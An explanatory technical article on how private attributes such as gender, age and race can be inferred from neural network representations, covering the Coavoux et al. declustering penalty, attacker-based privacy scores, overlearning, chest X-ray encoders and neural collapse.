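# Implicit clustering by private attributes in learned representations, and pairwise penalties against it

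## What does it mean for a model's internal representation to reveal a private attribute?

A neural network that classifies text first turns the text into a list of numbers, then makes its prediction from that list. The numbers tend to carry more information than the prediction needs. A network trained only to tell good reviews from bad ones may still give reviews by women and reviews by men systematically different numbers, so anyone who sees the numbers can guess the writer's gender with some success. Several training methods aim to prevent this. Pairwise methods add a penalty to the training loss (the quantity that training reduces) when the network gives similar numbers to texts by two people who share a private trait. Declustering, from *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) by Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen, is one such penalty.

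### The eavesdropper

Suppose a woman writes a hotel review on her phone. The app keeps the text on the phone, converts it into a vector of, say, 32 numbers, and sends these to a company's server, which returns "positive" or "negative". An eavesdropper on the connection sees only the 32 numbers, but has already collected a few thousand such vectors from reviewers whose gender they knew, and has fitted a small classifier to predict gender from them. They run the classifier on the new vector and it returns "woman".

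The part of the network that runs on the phone is the *encoder*, and the vector it produces is the *representation* of the review. Sentiment is the *task label*, the thing the network learned to predict. The writer's gender is a *private attribute*, a fact about her, other than the task label, that should stay hidden. The eavesdropper is the *attacker*. *How to Keep Text Private?* (Sousa and Kern, 2022) lists the usual private attributes, including age, gender, ethnicity, income, home address, marital status, health and political views.

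One application Coavoux and colleagues considered was a spam filter whose provider receives vectors instead of the mail itself. The provider should not be able to use those vectors to profile the user's correspondents. *Differentially Private Representation for NLP* (2020) reuses their scenario for phones that send representations to the cloud for grammar correction or translation.

With large language models, this arrangement is called split inference: the user's device runs the first few layers and a server runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker is the server itself, which follows the protocol faithfully but also tries to work out what the user typed. The attack rebuilds the whole text, with average recall above 98% on every Qwen3 model tested. However, that server has the encoder's weights and receives one vector for every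 token (a word or piece of a word). The eavesdropper on the hotel review attempts a much more modest attack, trying to infer a single fact from one vector for the whole text.

### Stated and implied attributes

Writers state some private facts outright, as when a reviewer mentions her husband or her sixtieth birthday, but readers have to infer others. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of a commuter who complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". The comment doesn't name a city, but GPT-4 inferred that the commuter was in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns.

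The commuter's clue was in what they said. Style, such as register, hedging and sentence length, can also point to a writer's age or gender, though less reliably than one might think. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) describes three students, aged 17, 28 and 45, who answered a question about happiness on a biology exam. Most of the frontier models in the study attributed the most formal and hedged answer to an adult, but the 17-year-old had written it. An attacker who relies on style may therefore do better than chance across thousands of writers and still be confidently wrong about any one of them.

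Deleting the stated facts from a text can make a private attribute harder to predict, but how much harder depends on the language, and deletion does not remove cues in the style. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested deletion in *Beyond Surface Cues*, using stories and news items that 12 language models had written in English, French and Chinese. They turned each text into a vector with a general-purpose encoder and trained a simple classifier on the vectors to predict the main character's gender. They scored it by AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random text about a woman above a random text about a man. An AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the full texts the AUC was at least 0.99. Deleting names and gender words cut it by 0.23 to 0.37 in English and by 0.32 to 0.34 in Chinese, but by less than 0.04 in French. French marks gender on nouns and adjectives, which probably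 accounts for most of the difference.

Memorisation, where a model reproduces passages of its training data, endangers the people whose text went into training. Inference from a representation is a separate risk to anyone who later uses the model, and as Staab and colleagues point out, it works on any text that reaches the model. The woman with the hotel review had no text in the training set, so removing text from it would not protect her. Coavoux and colleagues set out to protect users like her.

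### The three-phase test

To find out how much a representation gives away, Coavoux and colleagues carry out the attack themselves, in three phases:

1. Train the network on texts and task labels in the ordinary way, measure its accuracy on the task, and freeze it.
2. Run texts through the frozen encoder and store each representation beside the private attributes of its text.
3. Train a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the attributes from the representations, and measure its accuracy on texts it has not seen.

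Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a state after each word. They used the final state, a list of between 8 and 128 numbers, as the representation. The attacker was a small network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They trained it for 16 passes over the data and kept the version that did best on a separate development set, since a poorly trained attacker would make the representation seem more private than it was.

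A real attacker would not need the company's training data, because anyone who can run the encoder can feed it texts by writers whose attributes they know. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) describes an attacker with even less access, who has neither the encoder nor the original texts and learns only from labelled vectors.

The accuracy of a trained attacker is a stand-in for a more obvious measure, the mutual information between the representation and the attribute, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Coavoux and colleagues considered using mutual information but decided against it because it is hard to compute when the representation is continuous.

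### The privacy score and the majority baseline

For demographic attributes, their privacy score is $1 - X$, where $X$ is the attacker's accuracy averaged over gender and age. An attacker that averages 70% gives a score of 0.30, and a higher score means more privacy. For news articles, where the private attributes were the names of people in the text, they used one minus the attacker's F-score, which combines precision and recall.

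Whether 0.30 is a good score depends on the people in the test set. Suppose gender is the only attribute and 70 of 100 reviewers are men. An attacker that ignores the vectors and always answers "man" is right 70 times, so the score is 0.30 even though nothing has leaked. If only 50 of the 100 are men, constant guessing is right 50 times. An attacker that is right 70 times has then found information about gender in the vectors, but the score is still 0.30. The accuracy of always guessing the most frequent value is the *majority baseline*, and leakage is the attacker's accuracy above that baseline.

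The same thing happens in real data. Coavoux and colleagues used customer reviews from Trustpilot, along with the reviewers' self-reported gender and birth year. In the German reviews, the majority baselines are 75.2% for gender and 50.9% for age, an average of about 63%. In the French reviews, they are 61.0% and 50.1%, an average of just under 56%. An attacker with an average accuracy of 63% therefore does no better than the baseline on the German reviews, but beats it by more than seven points on the French. The score for a perfectly private representation of the German reviews is only about 0.37, though a reader might expect something near 1. Averaging also hides which attribute is exposed. On balanced data, an attacker with 90% accuracy on gender and 50% on age gets the same score as one with 70% on both, although the women in the first case are much worse off.

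The baseline can also mislead by hiding a weak signal, because a classifier can detect a private attribute and still be less accurate than one that always guesses the majority class. In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict an applicant's gender from 8,992 letters, 69% of them about men. The language model DistilBERT was right 99.9% of the time with gender words left in, and 63.3% of the time after the researchers replaced all male words with female ones. They call the second result well above chance, though answering "man" every time would have been right about 69% of the time. The classifier still detected a weak signal, since it labelled about 40% of the women's letters as women's, compared with 26% of the men's. A classifier with no information would have used that label equally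 often for both.

In the same study, the accuracy of Llama 2, a larger model, rose instead, from 61.2% to 69.0%, when the researchers masked a further set of telltale words. Its recall averaged over the two genders fell to 0.500. A classifier that answered "man" for every letter would get the same figures. These classifiers took the letters themselves as input rather than another network's representation of them, but accuracy can mislead in the same way for classifiers trained on representations. The simplest remedy is a balanced test set like Elazar and Goldberg's, on which guessing always gives 50% accuracy.

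### Why one failed attacker proves little

Elazar and Goldberg say that an attribute has *leaked* if a classifier can be trained to predict it from the representation better than chance, and that it is *guarded* otherwise. One successful classifier is enough to show a leak, but showing that an attribute is guarded requires ruling out every possible classifier. Coavoux and colleagues acknowledge that a representation should withstand any method of reconstruction and that they tried only one type.

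The problem is most serious for adversarial training, the main alternative to pairwise penalties. There, a simulated attacker learns to predict the private attribute from the representations while the encoder learns to make that attacker fail and to keep the task label predictable.

Elazar and Goldberg trained an encoder this way to predict the sentiment of tweets while hiding the author's race. After 50 passes over the data, the simulated attacker's accuracy was 49.0%, about chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data, which reached 56.0%. The encoder's output still contained some information about race that the first attacker had failed to detect. This is why the attacker in phase three has to be new. Coavoux and colleagues criticise an earlier study for using a single adversary both to train the model and to judge its privacy.

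An attacker can also miss information that is present in a representation by looking for it under the wrong description. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that had learned to predict moves in Othello. Linear classifiers applied to the network's internal states could tell black stones from white ones only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%.

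Or the attacker may have too little data. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, describe an auditor who tests one language model for gender information and gets an AUC of 1.0 on sentences that all contain a gender marker, 0.70 on a corpus where seven sentences in ten contain none, and 0.55 on a hundred sentences with sparser markers still. The model is the same each time. They derive the smallest fraction of marked texts at which a test can detect anything:

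$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_{1-\delta} + z_{1-\gamma})}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of texts, and $s$ is the distance between the two groups' average representations in units of the spread within each group. The two $z$ terms depend on how many false alarms ($\delta$) and misses ($\gamma$) the auditor will accept. If $s = 1$ and the auditor accepts 5% false alarms and 20% misses, about a quarter of 400 texts must carry a marker for the test to be reliable. With 10,000 texts, one in twenty is enough. If fewer texts carry a marker, a null result is uninformative about the model and should be reported as "underpowered", to use Hai and Li's term.

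Some models' internal states certainly contain whatever a text implies about its author. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that transformer language models, the kind behind current chatbots, map different texts to different internal states, and presents an algorithm that recovers the exact text from those states. The presence of information is therefore a rather blunt test of privacy. In practice, privacy depends on how easily an attacker with an ordinary classifier and a limited supply of labelled examples can extract the attribute, which depends on how the encoder arranges its representations.

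### Distance, clusters and the declustering hypothesis

A representation of 32 numbers is a point in a space with 32 dimensions, called the *representation space*. The distance between two representations is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. In two dimensions, for example, reviews at (1, 2) and (2, 2) are 1 apart, and reviews at (1, 2) and (5, 5) are 5 apart. A *cluster* is a group of points that lie closer to one another than to the points outside it.

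Training rewards a sentiment classifier for putting positive reviews in one region and negative reviews in another. In *implicit clustering*, reviews by people of the same gender or age also end up close together, although training doesn't reward this. If the two nearby reviews above come from women and the distant one from a man, an attacker who intercepts a new vector at (2, 3) needs only a few labelled examples per region to guess the writer's gender.

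Coavoux and colleagues base declustering on this idea. They suggest that private attributes, which they denote z, are easier to predict when the model "learns implicitly to cluster examples with similar z in the same regions" of the space. They call this an intuition, which is fair, because their experiments compare how well attackers do with and without a penalty on pairs of examples with similar z, but never measure whether the representations cluster without the penalty. The intuition also combines two claims: that ordinary training groups people by private attributes, and that this grouping is what lets the attacker succeed. If the second claim is wrong, a penalty could break up every cluster without changing the attacker's accuracy.

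## How much can an attacker read from models that were never trained on the attribute?

An undefended model is trained for its task with no penalty or other protection. How much an attacker can read from it ranges from nothing to nearly everything, depending on the attribute and the kind of input. An attacker can learn almost nothing about a reviewer's gender from the vector that a sentiment classifier computes for a Trustpilot review, but can sometimes tell a patient's sex almost without error from the vector for a chest X-ray.

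### Reviews, blog posts and news articles

Coavoux and colleagues attacked classifiers for three kinds of text. One was Trustpilot reviews from five countries, for which the classifiers predicted a rating on a five-point scale. The researchers kept only reviews by people who had given both their gender and birth year, and divided these reviewers into under 35 and over 45. Leaving out the ages in between probably makes age easier to predict than it would be for all reviewers. The training sets range from 9,136 reviews for French to 82,193 for Danish.

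The task label for the blog posts was the topic, which an algorithm had assigned from the words in each post. The bloggers were either under 20 or over 30, and Coavoux and colleagues sampled the posts so that each gender and age group made up about half. That left only 5,144 posts for training and 642 for testing.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Direct" is a classifier trained together with its encoder to predict gender and age, so its accuracy shows roughly how much the text itself reveals about them.

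| Texts | Gender: baseline | Gender: attacker | Gender: direct | Age: baseline | Age: attacker | Age: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Denmark | 61.6 | 62.0 | 70.5 | 58.4 | 63.4 | 78.0 |
| Reviews, France | 61.0 | 61.0 | 69.0 | 50.1 | 60.6 | 63.4 |
| Reviews, Germany | 75.2 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 50.9 | 58.6 | 75.2 |
| Reviews, UK | 58.8 | 59.9 | 70.0 | 56.7 | 61.8 | 76.3 |
| Reviews, US | 63.5 | 64.7 | 74.1 | 63.7 | 63.9 | 74.8 |
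| Blog posts | 50.0 | 63.9 | 65.7 | 50.3 | 55.8 | 56.1 |

The attacker predicts age 5 to 10.5 points better than the baseline in every country except the US. Its best result for gender is only 1.2 points above the baseline, in the US. That could be chance, because the standard error is about 0.9 points with 2,767 test reviews, and the table shows only the most successful attack across five encoder sizes. The reviews do contain clues to gender, since a model trained directly to predict it gains 8 to 11 points in four of the five countries. Training for sentiment either discarded most of those clues or left them in a form that this attacker couldn't use.

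An attacker could learn far more from the blog classifier's vectors, predicting gender with 63.9% accuracy, nearly as well as the classifier trained directly on gender. This is probably because of topic. If men and women tend to blog about different things, a vector that records the topic also contains some information about the writer's gender.

Coavoux and colleagues also tested adding two tokens to the start of each review that gave the reviewer's gender and age group. The attacker's accuracy on gender rose to 81.3% in the US, and on age to 75.3% in Denmark. But in France and Germany the attacker still did no better than the baseline on gender, and its accuracy on age in France fell from 60.6% to 57.1%. So this attacker can fail to recover a fact from a sentiment classifier's representation even when the input states it outright.

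The news articles came from two collections, AG news with four topics and Deutsche Welle with 20. The attacker predicted which of the five most frequently named people an article mentioned, with an F-score of 0.66 on AG news and 0.22 on Deutsche Welle. An attacker that never names anyone scores 0, but Coavoux and colleagues don't report the score for always naming the most common person, so it is hard to say how large these leaks are. They also suspect that the names correlate strongly with the topics. If so, the names are useful for classifying topics, and the leak is hardly incidental to that task.

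### Hidden states of large language models

An LSTM from 2018 with at most 128 numbers in its final state is a small model to attack by current standards. Large language models compute thousands of numbers for every token, and the developers of a system that uses one have to choose which of those numbers to store or send.

In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, to summarise hospital notes. They tried to predict each patient's recorded race from the model's internal states. The prompt contained the notes but not the race field. They balanced the test set across five racial categories, so random guessing would be 20% accurate. They trained two attackers, a logistic regression and a small neural network, on 20,000 vectors and tested them on 2,500.

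The attackers were right about 23% of the time when they used the state at the last token of the prompt, give or take one to two points, so this leak is probably real but tiny. The logistic regression was right about 32% of the time when it used the average of the states at all the tokens. Liu and colleagues suggest that averaging collects clues spread over many parts of the notes. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the hospital's own human-written summaries, and it was right 29.8% of the time, so the averaged vector contains about as much information about the attribute as one of those summaries.

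Some language models also keep a state of fixed size and update it with every token, as an LSTM does. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) describes an attack on this state in a Qwen model, using text by 300 synthetic authors. The attacker saw 8,192 numbers, which is 0.174% of the state, and none of the text. The age estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, against 11.30 for always guessing the median age. They fell within five years of the true age for 47.7% of authors, against 24.0% for the median guess. The attacker also beat the majority baseline on sex, relationship status and education. Synthetic authors may leave clearer clues than real ones, so these figures could overstate the risk to real users.

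### Attributes that the task does not need

In hospital notes or blog posts, the private attribute may be related to the task in ways that are hard to measure. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, looked for leaks on tasks for which the attribute is of little use. They use the term *overlearning* for cases where a network trained for a simple objective also learns to recognise things that aren't part of that objective.

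The experiments used seven networks trained on medical records, images and text. The attacker had a labelled set half the size of the training data and could run the encoder on it. The attack network had two hidden layers, with 256 and 128 units, and took as input the activations of the last layer before the prediction. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Data | Task label | Private attribute | Cramér's V | Baseline | Attacker |
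|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | Mortality index above zero | Age, in nine ranges | 0.149 | 16.00 | 32.52 |
| UTKFace photos | Gender | Race | 0.035 | 42.52 | 62.18 |
| FaceScrub photos | Gender | Identity, 500 people | 0.044 | 1.42 | 33.65 |
| Places365 photos | Indoors or outdoors | Type of scene, 365 types | 0.052 | 1.37 | 31.03 |
| Tweets | Author's age | Author, 151 people | 0.134 | 6.93 | 38.46 |
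| Yelp reviews | Review score | Author, 137 people | 0.033 | 15.88 | 33.09 |
| Photos of heads | Identity | Whether two heads come from one photo | – | 68.50 | 87.95 |

Cramér's V measures how strongly two categories are related, from 0 for no relation to 1 for a perfect one. Between gender and race in the UTKFace photos it is 0.035, so knowing someone's gender barely helps to guess their race. Using the gender classifier's vectors, the attacker still predicted race almost 20 points above the baseline.

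The low values of Cramér's V for identity and type of scene are puzzling. Each person in FaceScrub has one gender, so identity determines gender, and V would be 1 by the usual definition. But gender can't account for the leak. Knowing which of two classes an image belongs to can at most double the accuracy of the best guess, here from 1.42% to 2.84%, and the attacker reached 33.65%. The same argument applies to the scenes, where the limit would be 2.74%. It is weaker for the tweets, because age has more than two values in that data and narrows down the author further.

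The Yelp and Trustpilot attackers were trying to infer different things, so their results don't necessarily conflict, even though both networks predicted a review's score. Song and Shmatikov kept only Yelp users with at least 1,000 reviews, and the attacker had to identify which of these 137 people had written a new one. An attacker can recognise a prolific writer from their earlier reviews without any clue that distinguishes women's reviews from men's.

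Chhaglani (2026), in *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?*, tested four encoders that smart speakers and similar devices can use to recognise noises such as alarms and coughs. The attacker had one two-second clip of each of five people and had to identify the speaker in new clips. A logistic regression was right 43% of the time with the encoder that leaked least and 72% with the one that leaked most, compared with 20% for guessing. For gender, accuracy ranged from 73% to 100%, compared with 50% for guessing. However, the test used only 100 clips from three men and two women, and the same speakers could appear in both training and test clips. An attacker who can recognise the five voices also knows their genders, so the gender figures may not hold for strangers.

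Song and Shmatikov trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and then tried to infer race from their vectors for faces of four races. The attacker's accuracy was 61.95% for the network trained on White faces, 61.99% for Black, 60.85% for Asian and 60.81% for Indian, compared with 62.18% for the network trained on all races. None of the four networks could have learned to separate the races by comparing them, because each had seen only one. A pairwise penalty on race would also have no contrast to work with in such a training set, because every example has the same race.

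In a second kind of attack, the attacker has the network itself and re-trains it to predict the private attribute, using a labelled set only 2 to 10% as large as the original training data. Song and Shmatikov compared this with training a new network on the same small set. Re-training the gender classifier gave 7 to 15 points higher accuracy in predicting identity, and re-training the age classifier gave 7 to 13 points higher accuracy in predicting a tweet's author. On the health records there was no clear gain, and the re-trained network did slightly worse than the new one in three of five runs.

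### What the layers have in common

Song and Shmatikov trained pairs of networks on the same faces to find out where in a network overlearning happens. One network in each pair predicted gender and the other predicted race or identity. The researchers then compared the networks layer by layer using linear centred kernel alignment (CKA).

Suppose both networks process the same images. Let $X$ hold the first network's representations at some layer, with one row per image, and let $Y$ hold the second network's. After subtracting the mean from each column,

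$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \; \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator is large when images that are similar in one network are also similar in the other. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity are identical up to scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common.

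The early layers of the two networks became very similar early in training. A gender classifier and a race classifier apparently use much the same edges, textures and shapes. The early layers of one network had little in common with the late layers of the other. For FaceScrub, though, even the late layers of the gender and identity networks were similar, which fits the large leak of identity from that gender classifier. CKA shows only that the two networks arrange the faces in similar ways, not whether faces of the same race lie close together in either network.

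Song and Shmatikov conjecture that overlearning comes partly from the complexity of the training data. They draw on a theoretical result that large networks learn simple solutions when each class contains only a few distinct kinds of example. A gender classifier trained on a handful of men and women could rely on simple features, but one trained on hundreds has to learn more general features, which may also help tell people apart.

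Song and Shmatikov conjecture that more varied training data leads to more complex representations, and that these leak more. To test this, they trained one gender classifier on photos of 50 people and another on photos of 500, with the same number of photos and the same settings. The 50-person network's representations stayed closer to those of the random network it started from, which supports the first half of the conjecture. Testing the second half would require attacking both networks, but they report only the similarity measurements.

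### How much comes through an untrained network?

Song and Shmatikov compared their attacker with guessing. A stricter baseline is an attacker who gets vectors from an untrained network. If that attacker also does well, the attribute was already easy to read from the input and the encoder merely preserved it.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. Radiologists don't learn to tell a patient's race from a chest X-ray and apparently can't, but neural networks can. Glocker and colleagues trained a network to detect 14 conditions, using 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 patients, split into training, validation and test sets. They then replaced the network's last layer and trained only the new layer to predict race from its 1,024 inputs, so the attacker is a linear classifier. The table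 shows its AUC for distinguishing each racial group from the other two.

| What the encoder was trained on | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

A network with random weights already preserves most of the information the attacker can use. Training on disease adds some, but no more than training on non-medical photographs does, so it would be misleading to say that the disease detector had learned race. The same doubt applies to the gender classifiers trained on one race, because some of their 61 or 62% may have come directly from the pixels.

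The source of the leak makes no difference to the patient, but it matters for designing a penalty. The penalty has to make the encoder remove information about race that even a random network preserves, as well as stop training from adding more.

Training on disease also leaves out a lot of information about race and sex. When Glocker and colleagues trained a network on disease, race and sex together, its average AUC was about 0.17 higher for race and 0.07 higher for sex than the attacker achieved on the disease detector. The attacker's AUC for sex was still above 0.90 with all three trained encoders.

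Attackers can read the same attributes from more recent encoders. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) trained linear classifiers on vectors from three general-purpose encoders for 15,000 patients. DINOv2, a non-medical image encoder, gave an AUC of 0.98 for sex and 0.76 for race. RAD-DINO, a radiology encoder, gave 1.00 and 0.78, and BiomedCLIP, trained on biomedical images and text, gave 0.89 and 0.68. For age in four groups, the AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.90.

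Askari and Golnari also tested whether patients whose attributes were easy to read were easier to identify as members of the training set. On this data they were not, and the correlation stayed within 0.035 of zero in all 72 tests. A hospital that measures how well an attacker can read an attribute therefore learns little about whether an attacker can identify who was in the training data.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested whether a disease classifier needs the patient attributes that can be read from an encoder's vectors. They used 230,697 X-rays and six encoders. Sex was the easiest attribute to read, with an average AUC of 0.94, and the average AUC for telling Black patients from White ones was 0.83. They then subtracted from each vector the part that a linear regression could predict from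 the attribute, and retrained the disease classifier. Its AUC fell by less than 0.001 without sex, which was among the least useful attributes for the task, and by 0.0015 without race. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it lowered the classifier's AUC by 0.018.

There is some evidence that classifiers may use private attributes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained many disease classifiers and found that the ones from which age was easier to read also had larger gaps in error rates between age groups, with a correlation of 0.82 for the label "no finding". This could mean that the classifiers use age as a shortcut, or that age and disease are so closely related that a classifier can't learn one without the other. Kim and colleagues removed only linear information, so their experiment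 doesn't rule out subtler uses of sex or race.

### Which studies looked for clusters?

Nearly all of these figures measure predictability, meaning how well a trained attacker can predict the attribute. Coavoux and colleagues, Song and Shmatikov, and the language-model and sound studies did not measure clustering. Two of the X-ray studies did look at where the representations lie.

Glocker and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted 1,000 patients from each racial group along the first four directions. Healthy and diseased patients separated clearly. Younger patients grouped together close to the healthy ones, as one would expect if they are ill less often. The plots showed no obvious grouping by race or sex. Statistical tests showed some differences between racial groups, but none between men and women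 along any of the four directions. Yet a linear classifier on the same network's vectors predicted sex with an AUC above 0.90.

A plot of four directions out of 1,024 could easily miss a cluster. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, plotted the representations of six encoders trained to match X-rays with written reports, and found no clear patterns by sex, race or age. They also ran a more direct test, a k-nearest-neighbours attack, which gives each X-ray the attribute most common among the X-rays closest to it. This attack works only to the extent that patients with the same attribute are neighbours, so its AUC is a fair measure of implicit clustering.

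By this measure, encoders vary widely in how strongly they cluster patients by sex, with AUCs from 0.56 to 0.89. For age, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.77. For race, it ranged from 0.53 to 0.62, which is close to guessing. A neural network with one hidden layer predicted all three attributes much better from the same vectors, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.97 for sex, 0.77 to 0.84 for age and 0.67 to 0.80 for race.

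The clearest case is the encoder CXR-CLIP, whose AUC for race was 0.55 with nearest neighbours and 0.82 with a linear classifier. Vectors from patients of the same race were hardly closer to one another than to those from other patients, but an attacker could still infer race fairly well. Sourget and colleagues compared the average vectors of different patient groups and found small differences spread over many dimensions.

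## Why does training for one task group examples by another attribute?

Sourget and colleagues trained X-ray encoders only to match images with written reports, yet some encoders placed patients of the same sex near one another. Such grouping has three likely causes. The attribute may help to predict the task label, so that training builds it into the representation. It may shape the input, so that people who share it have similar inputs, which the encoder turns into similar vectors. Or the encoder may pick it up by accident and keep it, because the training loss does not penalise information the task does not need.

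### When the attribute helps with the task

An attribute lowers the training loss only if it helps predict the label beyond what the rest of the input provides. Suppose that half of all reviewers are women, and that 60% of women's reviews are positive but only 40% of men's. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. With no information about a review, the lowest loss a classifier can reach is 0.693. With only the writer's gender, it can reach 0.673, so training would favour an encoder that represents gender if no better information were available. But the words of the review predict its sentiment far better, and when a review contains "filthy room", the writer's gender adds almost nothing to the prediction.

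A correlation between sentiment and gender also groups reviews by gender, even if the encoder doesn't detect gender. If women write 60% of the positive reviews and men write 60% of the negative ones, an encoder that separates the reviews by sentiment also partly separates them by gender. An attacker who guesses "woman" in the positive region and "man" in the negative one is right 60% of the time. No encoder can prevent this without also hiding some of the sentiment.

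Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested how much correlation matters. They generated images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, which let them choose how often, say, a triangle was red. They trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to recognise one of the features, and then trained linear classifiers to read the others from the upper layers. At almost every strength of correlation, a feature correlated with the label was usually no easier to read than in an untrained network, and often harder, although they had expected it to become easier as the correlation grew. Training made the correlated feature slightly easier to read only when the two features matched with a probability of 0.9.

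Even an attribute that perfectly predicted the label did not always become easier to read from the representation. When colour and shape each determined the label, AlexNet's representation recorded colour almost perfectly, but shape was harder to read from some layers than it had been before training. The networks relied on whichever feature was easier to read from an untrained network. In another experiment, with strings of zeros and ones, a small network relied more on a simple feature that was right 80% of the time than on a more complicated one that was right 90% of the time.

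A moderate correlation between gender and sentiment is therefore a weak reason to expect a sentiment classifier to represent gender. Correlation isn't necessary either. Race and gender were almost unrelated in the face photos that Song and Shmatikov used, but their attacker still inferred race from a gender classifier.

### When the attribute shapes the input

Most encoders turn similar inputs into similar vectors, and they do so even before training. Suppose the first layer multiplies an input $x$ by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $1/m$. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

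$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - Wx' \rVert^2 = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2$$

so on average this layer leaves squared distances as they were. Later layers distort them, but inputs that start close together tend to stay closer than inputs that start far apart. If women's reviews share more words with one another than with men's, some grouping by gender exists before the network has seen a single label.

A network can encode an attribute before it has been trained. Glocker and colleagues could predict race fairly well from the features of a chest X-ray encoder with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen found that a linear classifier could read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. They also tested pictures of a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. From the same layer, a linear classifier identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared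 with 4.3% for guessing.

Training changes this starting point less than one might expect. Hermann and Lampinen compared which images each network represented as similar and found that networks trained on one feature resembled untrained networks more than they resembled networks trained on a different feature.

An encoder groups examples more strongly by an attribute that affects more of the input. The shape of a face affects many pixels, while a reviewer's age can affect only the choice and order of words in a review. Many reviews contain no word that a younger or older person would have avoided.

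### When nothing rewards forgetting

The sentiment classifier represents each review as 32 numbers. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of them and predicts "positive" if the sum is high enough. The prediction therefore depends only on where the review lies along one direction in the 32-dimensional space, and reviews can differ in the other 31 directions without affecting the loss. A classifier with five possible ratings uses at most four directions, which leaves at least 28.

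*The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* (2025) expresses a related point as a formula for data with labels at two levels, such as "animal" and "dog". The probability that a model gives to "dog" is the probability of "animal" times the probability of "dog" among animals. Taking minus the logarithm and averaging over examples gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fine}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{coarse}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{intra-class}}$$

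where the last term counts only confusions between fine classes under the same coarse label. A network trained on coarse labels minimises the first term alone. That loss doesn't reward it for telling dogs from cats, or for treating them alike.

Training can still remove information that the loss doesn't depend on. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, features unrelated to the label became harder to decode than in the untrained network, though decoding accuracy stayed above chance. Gradient descent tends to find simple solutions, and developers often add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Both can gradually remove information the task doesn't use. A well-known prediction is that the last layer loses all of this information.

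### Neural collapse

The prediction comes from *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), by Papyan, Han and Donoho, who kept training image classifiers past the point where the classifiers stopped making errors on the training set. The last-layer vectors of images with the same label drew together. The class averages became equally far apart, with equal angles between them, and the weights of the final layer lined up with those averages. The networks came to assign each image to the class with the nearest average. This pattern is called *neural collapse*.

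The drawing together of same-label vectors is the part that bears on privacy. Papyan, Han and Donoho measure it by

$$\mathrm{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right)$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the vectors around their class averages, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages themselves, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse. The value falls towards zero as training goes on. If it reached zero, every positive review in the training set would have the same vector, and an attacker could learn nothing from that vector except that the review was positive.

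An $\mathrm{NC}_1$ value close to zero offers much less protection than a value of exactly zero. $\mathrm{NC}_1$ compares the spread within classes with the distance between them, but does not measure how the remaining spread is arranged. If all the women's positive reviews were at 10.00 along some direction and all the men's at 10.01, $\mathrm{NC}_1$ would be tiny, but an attacker could subtract 10, multiply by a thousand and separate them without error.

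Exact collapse also follows partly from the theory's simplifying assumptions. Many of the proofs use an *unconstrained features model*, in which the optimiser can place the representation of each training example anywhere. The input plays no role, so differences between women's and men's reviews can't separate their representations. Tirer, Huang and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse*, point out that real networks typically don't reach exact collapse, because the last layers can't freely rearrange the features they receive from earlier layers. These results also concern training examples, whereas an attacker intercepts new ones, and earlier studies disagree about whether collapse extends to new examples.

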